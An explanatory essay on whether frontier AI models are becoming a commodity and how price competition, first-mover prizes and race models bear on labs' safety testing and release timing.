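# How AI firms compete when they expect models to become a commodity

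## What it means to expect AI models to become a commodity

An AI model is a program that learns its behavior from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. The few companies that build them, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they spend billions of dollars a year on computing. The return they expect on that spending matters for safety, because testing a model and fixing its faults takes time, and a company that fears releasing its model too late has a reason to skimp on both.

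Some people in the industry expect the first firm to build AI at or above human level to gain a commercial or strategic advantage that followers cannot overcome. Others expect models to become a commodity and profits to come from advertising, cloud computing, chips or finished products instead.

### What makes a good a commodity

A commodity is a good whose sellers' versions are so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. Commoditization is the process by which a product becomes one. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software, former Microsoft product manager Joel Spolsky argued that a product is not truly a commodity until its switching cost is zero, even if the product is free. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. Spolsky considered hard drives a commodity because he had moved them from IBM computers into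 Dells, and the Dells started up normally. Free web browsers still had a switching cost, because he was used to a keyboard shortcut in one that its rival lacked.

AI models become a commodity only if they are similar in quality and customers can easily switch between them. There also have to be several sellers, and they have to be able to copy one another's improvements. Otherwise, the first real improvement would make one seller's model better than the rest.

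In a simple economic model known as the Bertrand paradox, two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive the price down to the cost of making one more unit. Suppose each unit costs either firm $1 to make. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take every customer. The first then cuts its price to $2.80, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $1, where neither gains from another cut. For an AI company, that price would cover only the cost of running the model once more, and none of the cost of training it.

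Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that selling access to models comes unusually close to this textbook case. At least three labs have stayed at the frontier with models of similar performance and cost, and customers can see the similarity in public tests. Software that sends a request to whichever provider the customer prefers removes most of the work of switching. Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that recouping $4–8 trillion of AI infrastructure over five years at a 5% net margin would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output. This calculation overstates the revenue needed, because net margin is normally what remains after a firm has deducted the depreciation of its equipment, but correcting for this does not change the direction of the argument.

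AI is easier to copy than technologies such as advanced chipmaking. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) lists several ways that knowledge spreads from one developer to others. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, which is called distillation. And some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's products or paid access. Open-weight models hold prices down because customers can switch to them if the most advanced models are too expensive. They also let anyone with enough skill remove the developer's safeguards.

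### The layers of the industry

The expectation applies to models, which are only one layer of the AI business. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, divides the business into infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure includes chip companies such as Nvidia, which design the processors, and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which fill data centers with them and rent out the computing power. AI labs use that computing power to train and run their models. Application companies sell finished products built on models, often ones made by another company. A company can work in more than one layer. Google works in all three, and OpenAI sells both a model and an application, ChatGPT.

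Most of the money enters the AI supply chain from the consumers and businesses that use models. Consumers pay for subscriptions or see advertisements. Businesses that build on a model reach it through an API, an interface that lets their software use the model. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. Labs pass much of this income on to cloud companies, which use it to buy chips.

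Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its share sale, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in October in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About four-fifths of that came from businesses that pay according to use. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, and computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost another $9.7 billion. Anthropic has also promised cloud companies at least $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion including leases on chips. It owes much of that however little its customers use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend, as one would expect of a seller worried about low switching costs.

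Cloud providers also invest in the labs that develop the models. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The investors received shares in the labs and certain rights to their revenue. The deals also require the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff call circular spending.

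How much good a technology does doesn't determine who profits from it. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s. Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared, and the companies that got rich were the ones that later ran services over the cables. One of their colleagues blames regulation, not competition, for the poor returns of railroads and telecom firms, so the history alone doesn't settle who will profit from AI. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo see the labs as squeezed between customers who can leave at once and suppliers with something close to a monopoly. They expect the gains to go to chips and physical infrastructure, and to the organizations that put models to work.

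### Making the other product cheap

A firm in one layer may have good reason to want the next layer commoditized. Spolsky's essay explains this through complements, products that are worth more when another product is cheap. For example, when flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need somewhere to sleep, so Miami's hotels fill up and can raise their rates. Spolsky advised companies to push their product's complement down to the commodity price, the lowest that sellers of indistinguishable goods can sustain, in order to increase demand for their own product. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the strategy, notes that Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had discussed it at length in their 1999 book *Information Rules* and probably influenced Spolsky.

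His best example is the IBM personal computer. IBM built it from off-the-shelf parts and published the specifications so that dozens of firms would make cheap memory cards and printers for it, and they did. But Microsoft had licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, and it went on to license the same system to manufacturers that had used IBM's manual to clone the machine. The computer itself became a cheap complement to the operating system, and Microsoft could charge for its software on every one. Sun Microsystems, which sold hardware, did worse. It backed free software, which made software cheap, but it also promoted Java, a language that lets programs run on anyone's hardware, which made hardware cheap too.

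AI models are a complement in this sense for a company that makes its money from advertising, cloud rental or chips, and commentators often interpret Meta's free release of its Llama models this way. A firm that follows this strategy both expects models to become a commodity and tries to make them one, though it may fail.

### What the runner-up gets

The two expectations differ most over what happens to the company that comes second. If models are becoming a commodity, the follower has nearly the same product some months later, and at lower cost, because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release was enough to show competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months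 later. Being first can even be ruinous. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize for the work in 1979, but EMI spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980.

If the prize is decisive, the follower gets little, and there are economic reasons to expect such a prize. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two competing economies to find when an early lead becomes self-reinforcing. The best-known route is AI that speeds up AI research. A lead can also grow because wide use yields experience that improves the technology and so attracts more use, or because the income pays for chips and data centers that the follower cannot match. Past certain thresholds, even a modest lead compounds until no feasible policy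 lets the follower catch up in the time that matters. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, give a reason at the level of the firm. Training costs a great deal and each further use very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost, and the market for the best models tends toward one seller or a few. The most extreme outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Someone who expects a decisive prize can accept that models have been easy to copy so far, because the claim is about what happens once AI does the research.

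Imitation also erodes the lead in many of Sytsma's simulations, so they show that a decisive lead is possible but not how likely it is. They assume that AI can replace human labor completely and that it works reliably. They also model economies, and a country could keep a lasting lead while its companies copied each other every few months. Arbel and Tokson allow that self-improving AI might be the exception to their argument, but only if the returns to it grow exponentially, which they doubt.

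### Words, spending and the market

Arguments about what each firm expects often confuse what the firm says, what its spending implies it believes, and what is true of the market. The first two are the firm's stated belief and revealed belief, and the firm can be wrong about the third.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to tell what an AI firm expects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the core of the company's plan is AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. That is close to describing a contest for a decisive prize. In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut its token prices, which is a risk firms face when their product becomes a commodity. A prospectus has to list risks, however remote, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's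 managers believe.

How a firm divides its spending is better evidence of whether it expects models to become a commodity than how much it spends. Garicano and Saa-Requejo interpret the hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into the labs as one large bet that whoever has the most capable model will capture the value, and they think the bet is a bad one. But they also point out that a lab has to put its earnings into the next training run or the others catch up. Even a firm that did not expect the leader to capture the value would have to do the same to keep its customers. It helps more to know how much the firm spends on automating research, how much it spends on sales staff and finished products, and what it gives away.

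It is not yet clear whether AI models are becoming a commodity. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency toward monopoly at the frontier and fierce competition behind it. In 2026, several labs still share the frontier, and CNAS treats the extent of commoditization as an open question. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving tokens, while in the Bertrand model the two figures would be close. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute the gap to a temporary scarcity of computing power and expect prices to fall when it ends.

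A firm can also prepare for both outcomes. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in frontier labs, rent computing power to them and develop their own AI products, so they stand to gain whether one model dominates or all models become cheap. The labs hedge by building products that customers will find harder to leave than an API. OpenAI, for example, has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT.

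People who take the commodity expectation seriously disagree about how it affects safety. Some think it weakens the race, because a firm that loses little by coming second can take the time to test its models. Others think firms keep racing on price, speed and distribution, and that crowded competition pushes them to release sooner and spend less on safety research, a danger Vipra and Korinek raised in 2023. A third view is that buyers with many similar models to choose from can insist on the safer one, which CNAS considers more plausible for governments and businesses than for consumers.

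## The case that a smaller prize weakens the race

A company that spends three more months testing a model starts earning from it three months later, which costs it money in any market. A rival may also get ahead in that time, and the cost of that depends on how much the lead is worth. The argument that commoditization makes AI safer depends on this second cost being small.

### A race without a finish line

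Arbel and Tokson mainly criticize the idea of a race between the United States and China, but they think the case for racing is even weaker in business. AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the space race. Few AI products have network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as more people join, as with telephones. A leader therefore has little to keep its customers from leaving once a rival catches up.

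Rivals catch up partly by using the leader's work. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its models in order to train their own. A breakthrough can also shift competition to areas where followers can compete more easily. Before OpenAI's o1, much of the American lead rested on chips and capital. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 shifted attention to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves.

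Some technologies don't leak like this. The makers of stealth aircraft, and of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, have kept their leads for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. AI differs less from these technologies than they suggest, since frontier labs also need data centers that take years and billions of dollars to build.

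Arbel and Tokson expect that if policymakers dropped the idea of a race, labs would weigh safety more carefully against the benefits of advanced AI, "if only to avoid liability". They offer no evidence that labs would do so, and accept that normal competitive pressure would continue. Formal models can address how strong that pressure would be.

### What a team loses by coming second

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and the winner then receives a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster, and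 everyone receives 0.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team gets a payoff of 1 − e if the winner's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. Enmity is the closest thing in the model to the size of the prize, because it measures the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second.

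When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins. It keeps only as much safety as it can without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. When e is 0.2 or lower, the winner takes every precaution. Lower enmity also reduces the risk when teams know only their own capabilities, or don't know any team's capabilities.

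Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models another way to reduce it, in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. If each firm pledges half and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, the pledge multiplies enmity by 0.625, and the chance of disaster in the example above drops from 80% to 68%. Commoditization might also reduce enmity, by shrinking the winner's profit through competition.

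But only the relative gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs affects firms' behavior here. Bova and colleagues show that reducing both payoffs in the same proportion doesn't change firms' decisions. Lower profits across the industry therefore don't make it safer unless the winner's relative advantage also shrinks. Information also affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A commodity market gives firms this information, because buyers need public comparisons of the models on sale.

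### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) expresses the argument in months and probabilities. In its model, labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research (fixed at 5%) and customers. More capability research shortens this period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership.

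Gan's main inputs are three companies, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example", so they and every result that Gan derives from them describe a scenario and are not estimates.

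Slowing down helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Delay also adds risk, because the labs spend longer with dangerous models at each level. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. When the labs are racing, V is 8.3% a month, so one month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

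A lab compares this benefit with what it gains by speeding up. Suppose three labs are evenly matched and the prize is worth 3B. If one arrives a month earlier, it earns its profits a month sooner, which makes them 0.25% more valuable at a discount rate r of 0.25% a month. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3% to about 35%. The extra 1.7 percentage points are worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the lab's expected stake of 2B (its own B plus a third of the prize). In total the lab gains 2.75%.

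A month of delay by one lab removes only a third of the hazard that a month of delay by all three would remove. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, or V at least 8.25%. Gan calls this the racing hurdle, and writes it for any number of labs as

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much timing affects who wins the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). In the example, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The Nr term, which reflects impatience and the shared hazard, adds 0.75% to the hurdle, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5%.

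A rule that set one pace for all the labs would need a V of only 0.25%, because some lab wins the prize whatever the pace and the rule accounts for all of the hazard. V falls as research slows, so labs that need a lower V settle at a slower pace.

| Scenario | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing, prize worth 3B | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
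| Three labs racing, prize worth B | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing, prize worth 3B | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four labs racing, prize worth 3B | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

### Shrinking the prize

Suppose the labs come to expect that the prize, Π, will be worth only B, the value of the business each of them keeps anyway, instead of 3B. π then falls from 3/6 to 1/4. The contest's part of the hurdle halves to 3.75%, which brings the whole hurdle to 4.5%. The labs cut research from half of their computing power to about a twelfth. Takeoff lasts 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. The delay is modest for such a large cut in research because computing power keeps doubling every six months.

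Halving κ has the same effect on the hurdle as halving π, since the two enter it only as a product. Commoditization could also lower κ. Gan notes that being first may not settle who leads if customers can switch to a later model. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time at the original κ, but would win about 44% of the time at half that value.

The size of the prize also affects the risk more than safety effort does. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing labs would respond by doing more capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 8% if the labs put the same share into safety but weren't racing.

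However, π depends on the prize relative to B, and commoditization may shrink B too. If price competition cuts both in the same proportion, π stays at one half and the labs race as before. If B falls to a third while the prize stays the same, π rises to 0.75. The labs then put everything they can into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. A lab that earns almost nothing from selling ordinary models has little to lose, so even a modest prize can dominate its decisions. The argument that a smaller prize weakens the race therefore fits a company with a large business elsewhere, such as advertising or cloud computing, better than one that earns money only from its models.

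Gan set κ to the value that makes three labs choose to use half of their computing power for research, as the scenario requires, rather than measuring how much real labs care about being first. Since Nr accounts for only 0.75% of an 8.3% hurdle, the contest has to account for the rest. If labs do that much research for another reason, such as keeping customers who would otherwise leave, a smaller prize would slow them less.

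The result also depends on how dangerous the labs think full speed is. A smaller prize removes a reason to hurry, but in this model only the fear of catastrophe makes labs slow down. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, labs with no contest still put 5.2% of their computing power into research, compared with 0.33% in the main case. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make labs race at the assumed pace or faster, even with no prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5–10%, though these are not specific to a full-speed takeoff.

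The model also leaves out harm to anyone but the labs. In the model, a catastrophe matters to a lab because it ends the lab's business. Fraud, faulty medical advice or a cyberattack by a customer would leave most of that business intact, so under this argument a lab has little reason to slow down to prevent them.

### If every lab published its findings

Gan considers a world in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities. The labs then share one frontier and none can get ahead, so moving faster no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. When one lab does more research, it brings every lab's arrival forward and raises the hazard they all face in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard against the value of arriving sooner, as it would under a common rule. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25%, and the labs slow to the pace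 of a common rule without having to agree on one.

Removing the contest by itself would leave the hurdle at 0.75%, because a lab with a separate frontier still bears only a third of the hazard it adds. Open publication does better by putting all the labs' research into a shared pool. This goes further than Arbel and Tokson's point about leaks, because a firm whose discoveries reach its rivals immediately has less to gain from speed and must also take into account that it speeds up everyone else.

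Real releases fall short in three ways. A late release gives its publisher a head start. Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry it along. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. A company that releases an open-weight model months after training it, and keeps its training methods private, has released something closer to a product than a published finding. Gan's model also defines the danger as AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so it leaves out what criminals might do with a freely available AI model.

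### Labs that disagree about the prize

The results so far assume that all labs share the same expectation, but one lab may expect a commodity while its rivals expect to win everything. Gan's closest result is for one lab that slows alone to the pace of the common rule, which is nearly the pace a lab indifferent to the prize would choose. Its two rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

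A smaller prize can make rivals less willing to match a slowdown. With three labs and a prize worth less than 3B, a small slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up slightly. The slowdown raises each rival's chance of winning closer to 50%, where extra speed changes that chance most. With a larger prize, the rivals' better odds already make them so much richer that any further gain matters less in proportion, so they slow down too.

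Arbel and Tokson warn that belief in a race can create one, because each side's investment convinces the other that the contest is real. By the same reasoning, commoditization would weaken the race only if each lab expected it and believed that its rivals did too.

### More sellers, and more alike

A commodity needs several sellers, and in most of these models extra competitors make the race worse. With the prize at 3B, Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. As labs are added, each bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival that could take the prize. With four labs, each puts all the computing power it can into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

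Over a wide range, the smaller prize still has a larger effect than the added labs. By Gan's formula, four labs competing for a prize worth B would have a hurdle of 5.5%, well below the 8.3% for three labs competing for 3B. With the smaller prize, it would take nine labs to bring the hurdle back to 8.3%. But this assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each lab may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

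Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

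Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the first firm to reach AGI gains enormous value. Their warning is about a crowded race for a decisive prize, so it doesn't show that a crowded commodity market is dangerous. It does apply if many firms enter because models are easy to copy and each still hopes its next model will win the race.

Similarity between models can also encourage firms to release them too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A stronger first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely, which supports the case for a smaller prize. But a closer correlation between the two systems' risks also makes premature release more likely. When the risks are closely correlated and a cautious firm finds that its own system is safe, its rival's is probably safe too,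 and the rival has already taken the customers. Commodity models built with the same methods, or trained on one another's outputs, are likely to share faults.

Choi and colleagues also find an opposing effect. When testing reveals little and the systems are alike, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what goes wrong. Waiting helps the cautious firm, but it can learn only if another firm releases an unproven system.

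### The income of a commodity seller

In Gan's model, labs care only about what they will own at the end of the takeoff period. The model leaves out what customers pay them along the way, which is most of a commodity seller's business. Including that revenue could slow a lab down, since computing power used to serve customers earns money now, or speed it up, if customers pay for better models.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that earn profits continuously. Improving the technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits, but a firm that stops improving it can keep selling what it has. In one of their examples, β is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own technology when market shares stay fixed, and γ measures how much its market share depends on being ahead. Firms with equally advanced technology stop improving it by the time the rate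 of disaster reaches β + γ/2. If γ is zero, they split the market evenly whatever they do, and they stop when the rate reaches β, as a monopolist would.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with β = 0.3 and a disaster rate that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at 40% per unit of time. With γ = 1, the formula implies that the firms may run a risk of disaster as high as 78%. With γ = 0, the figure is 22%. These inputs are as hypothetical as Gan's, but the results suggest that removing the reward for being ahead greatly reduces the risk, though firms still take whatever risk the technology's own profits justify.

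The later *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms can hold each other to a safe pace if the danger is high enough relative to the profits from racing together. Restraint becomes easier to sustain if a firm earns less from its own progress. But it becomes harder if a rival's progress does a firm less harm, because racing together is then more profitable for both.

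The incentive to race depends partly on who keeps the gains from better models. If every seller improves at once and competition passes the whole benefit to customers, no seller gains by hurrying. But customers who can switch freely can all move to whichever model is slightly better this month, and a seller with little other income may find even a brief lead worth hurrying for.

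## The case that the race moves to price, speed and distribution

A firm that no longer expects to win by having the best model still has to compete for customers, which it can do by charging less, releasing sooner or reaching them before its rivals do. Safety work adds cost and delay, so firms may have as much reason to cut it as when they were racing to build the most advanced AI.

### What disappears with the margin

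When firms compete on price to sell identical goods (Bertrand competition), the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. That leaves no money for spending that neither the law nor customers require. A firm with a healthy margin can pay for extra testing, perhaps because its managers care about safety or worry about its reputation. Without that margin, a firm that pays for extra testing has to sell at a loss or raise its price and lose customers.

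Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, made a similar argument about child labor and corruption. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and the incomes of business owners, who then become less willing to pay for ethical conduct. This can happen even if the owners are no greedier than anyone else. Shleifer also thought that competition might improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and people pay more for ethical conduct as their incomes rise. However, the harm could occur before societies become rich enough for this to help.

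Price competition squeezes margins fully only if each seller has enough capacity to serve the whole market. While computing power is scarce, the cheapest seller runs out of capacity and the remaining customers have to pay more elsewhere, so the argument is partly a prediction about what happens when supply catches up with demand.

### A safeguard that buyers cannot see

Suppose, using invented numbers, that serving a million tokens costs $1.00 and that safeguards, such as request filters and misuse monitoring, add $0.10. A careful seller has to charge at least $1.10 to break even. If buyers can't see the safeguards, a seller without them can charge $1.09, take every customer and keep $0.09 per million tokens. Competition from a second seller without safeguards then pushes the price down to $1.00. At that price, a careful seller serving 10 trillion tokens a month would lose $1 million a month,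 so it drops the safeguards or leaves the market, unless it has other income to pay for them.

If buyers could see the safeguards and valued them at $0.15, the careful seller would win the sale at $1.10. This supports leaving safety to customers, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among firms building on a model generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But if the safeguards were worth only $0.04 to the buyer, the buyer would choose the careless seller even with perfect information, although the safeguards would prevent $0.50 of harm to other people.

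Some buyers would even pay to avoid a safeguard. The driver of a polluting car wants it to pass its emissions test, though other people breathe the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a study of service stations that cheat on these tests, found that stations appear to cheat more when they risk losing customers to rivals, according to a summary in The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012). A customer of an AI firm who finds refusals annoying, or who wants help with fraud, is in a similar position to the driver.

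Competition doesn't always lead to misconduct. The economist John Thanassoulis finds that markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to it if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches. An AI company could do this by specializing in, say, medicine, but then it would no longer be selling a commodity.

Some evidence supports the assumption that buyers can't see what they are getting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints they tested (the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests for a particular model), 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when reached through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful output were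 sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. Researchers had used services of this kind in 187 academic papers, so even expert buyers can miss the difference. However, the audit covered a gray market, so its failure rate is weak evidence about established cloud companies.

Hosts of open-weight models also have a reason to save money by secretly serving a smaller or compressed version, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. A dishonest host may recognize an auditor's questions and send those to the real model. Compression can change a model's safety by accident, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

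Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and the same model hosted by other companies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the anomalies users reported to wrong settings, which suggests carelessness more than fraud. Moonshot now publishes a tool for checking hosts. The tool's six benchmarks cover skills such as reading images, mathematics and programming. None tests safeguards, so buyers can use the tool to judge a host's quality but not its safety.

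### Costs per use and costs per release

Filters and monitoring cost money every time someone uses the model. If a law made every seller pay an extra $0.10 for them on each $1.00 of use, the price would rise to $1.10 and customers would cover the cost. The cost is a problem for a seller only because its rivals can skip it.

Testing before release is different because the firm pays for it once, say $20 million (another invented figure). Serving the next million tokens costs the same whether or not the firm tested the model, so under Bertrand competition the price doesn't cover testing, even when every seller tests. Some sellers would have to leave before the rest could charge enough to recover the cost. The cost per token also depends much more on scale. Testing adds $0.20 per million tokens for a firm that serves 100 trillion tokens, but only $0.02 for one that serves 1,000 trillion. A small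 developer therefore saves more per token by skipping the tests than a large one does.

A new model may earn a good margin until rivals match it, and delaying its release shortens that period. If rivals will match it in six months whatever the firm does, a two-month delay costs a third of the model's profit. If they will take five years, the same delay costs a thirtieth. A firm whose models lose their value quickly can therefore be in a great hurry without expecting any decisive prize. A seller with no margin loses no profit by waiting, however, which supports the argument that commoditization weakens the race.

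### When firms release too early

Choi and colleagues model two firms over two periods. Each firm chooses whether to release its system now or test it first. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, costs the firm a liability L, and comes off the market. If both firms release now, they split the market and its losses. If only one does and its system is safe, it keeps more than half the market, a share k, when the other arrives.

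Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe and L is 1. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period (a 45% chance of gaining 1, minus a 55% chance of losing 1). If both release, each expects to lose 0.05. Suppose also that testing finds every fault, so the firms would earn more in total by waiting.

Releasing early still brings a larger market share later, but this matters only if both systems are safe, since otherwise there is no rival to hold off. If the systems' risks are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time. If the early firm's market share, k, is 80%, it gains 30 percentage points over an equal split, which is worth about 0.06 on average. That covers the 0.05 loss from releasing alongside a rival but not the 0.10 loss from releasing alone. Each firm will therefore do what it expects the other to do, whether that is waiting or releasing early.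 Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome where both release early to fear of missing out.

If the two systems have exactly the same faults, both are safe 45% of the time. The expected gain rises to 0.135, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. Similar technology can therefore make a race worse without making either system more dangerous.

Weaker tests can lead one firm to wait and learn from the other's release. The table shows how the outcome depends on k and test quality, with the other numbers unchanged.

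| Share the early firm keeps (k) | Are the systems' risks related? | Unsafe systems that testing finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | All | Both release or both wait |
| 80% | Identical | All | Both release |
| 55% | Identical | All | Both wait |
| 80% | Identical | 75% | Both release |
| 55% | Identical | 75% | One releases, the other waits and learns |

Commoditization makes systems more alike, which raises the gain from going early, but if customers can switch easily, it also lowers k, which reduces that gain. As k approaches one half, the gain disappears, however similar the systems are. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models to weaken the first-mover advantage.

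In an extension of the model, price competition also reduces the profit on each customer. Each firm then has less reason to release early, because its profit shrinks while its liability does not, so untested systems reach the public less often. But the firms' joint interest in early release falls even further, so in some cases there is a wider range of conditions under which competition makes them release earlier than would be best for the two together. The model does not include spending on safety, so it cannot show how thin margins affect the quality of testing.

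### The contest for customers

The case for a continued race is stronger if the first-mover advantage comes from something other than the model. Choi and colleagues list several possible sources. Users' corrections and habits provide data for improving the product. An AI agent that has learned someone's preferences is hard to replace, as is one that a company has built into its daily work. Even if two firms' models are interchangeable, the firm that signs up a customer first could usually keep them.

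Commoditization gives firms more reason to compete on price, speed and distribution, since they no longer earn a margin on the model itself. A firm may sell below cost to gain users, or release an agent before testing it properly so that customers get used to it rather than to a rival's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A commodity seller may cut testing short for fear of losing a generation of customers, just as a firm with a frontier model might for fear of missing a decisive prize.

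### An experiment on corner-cutting

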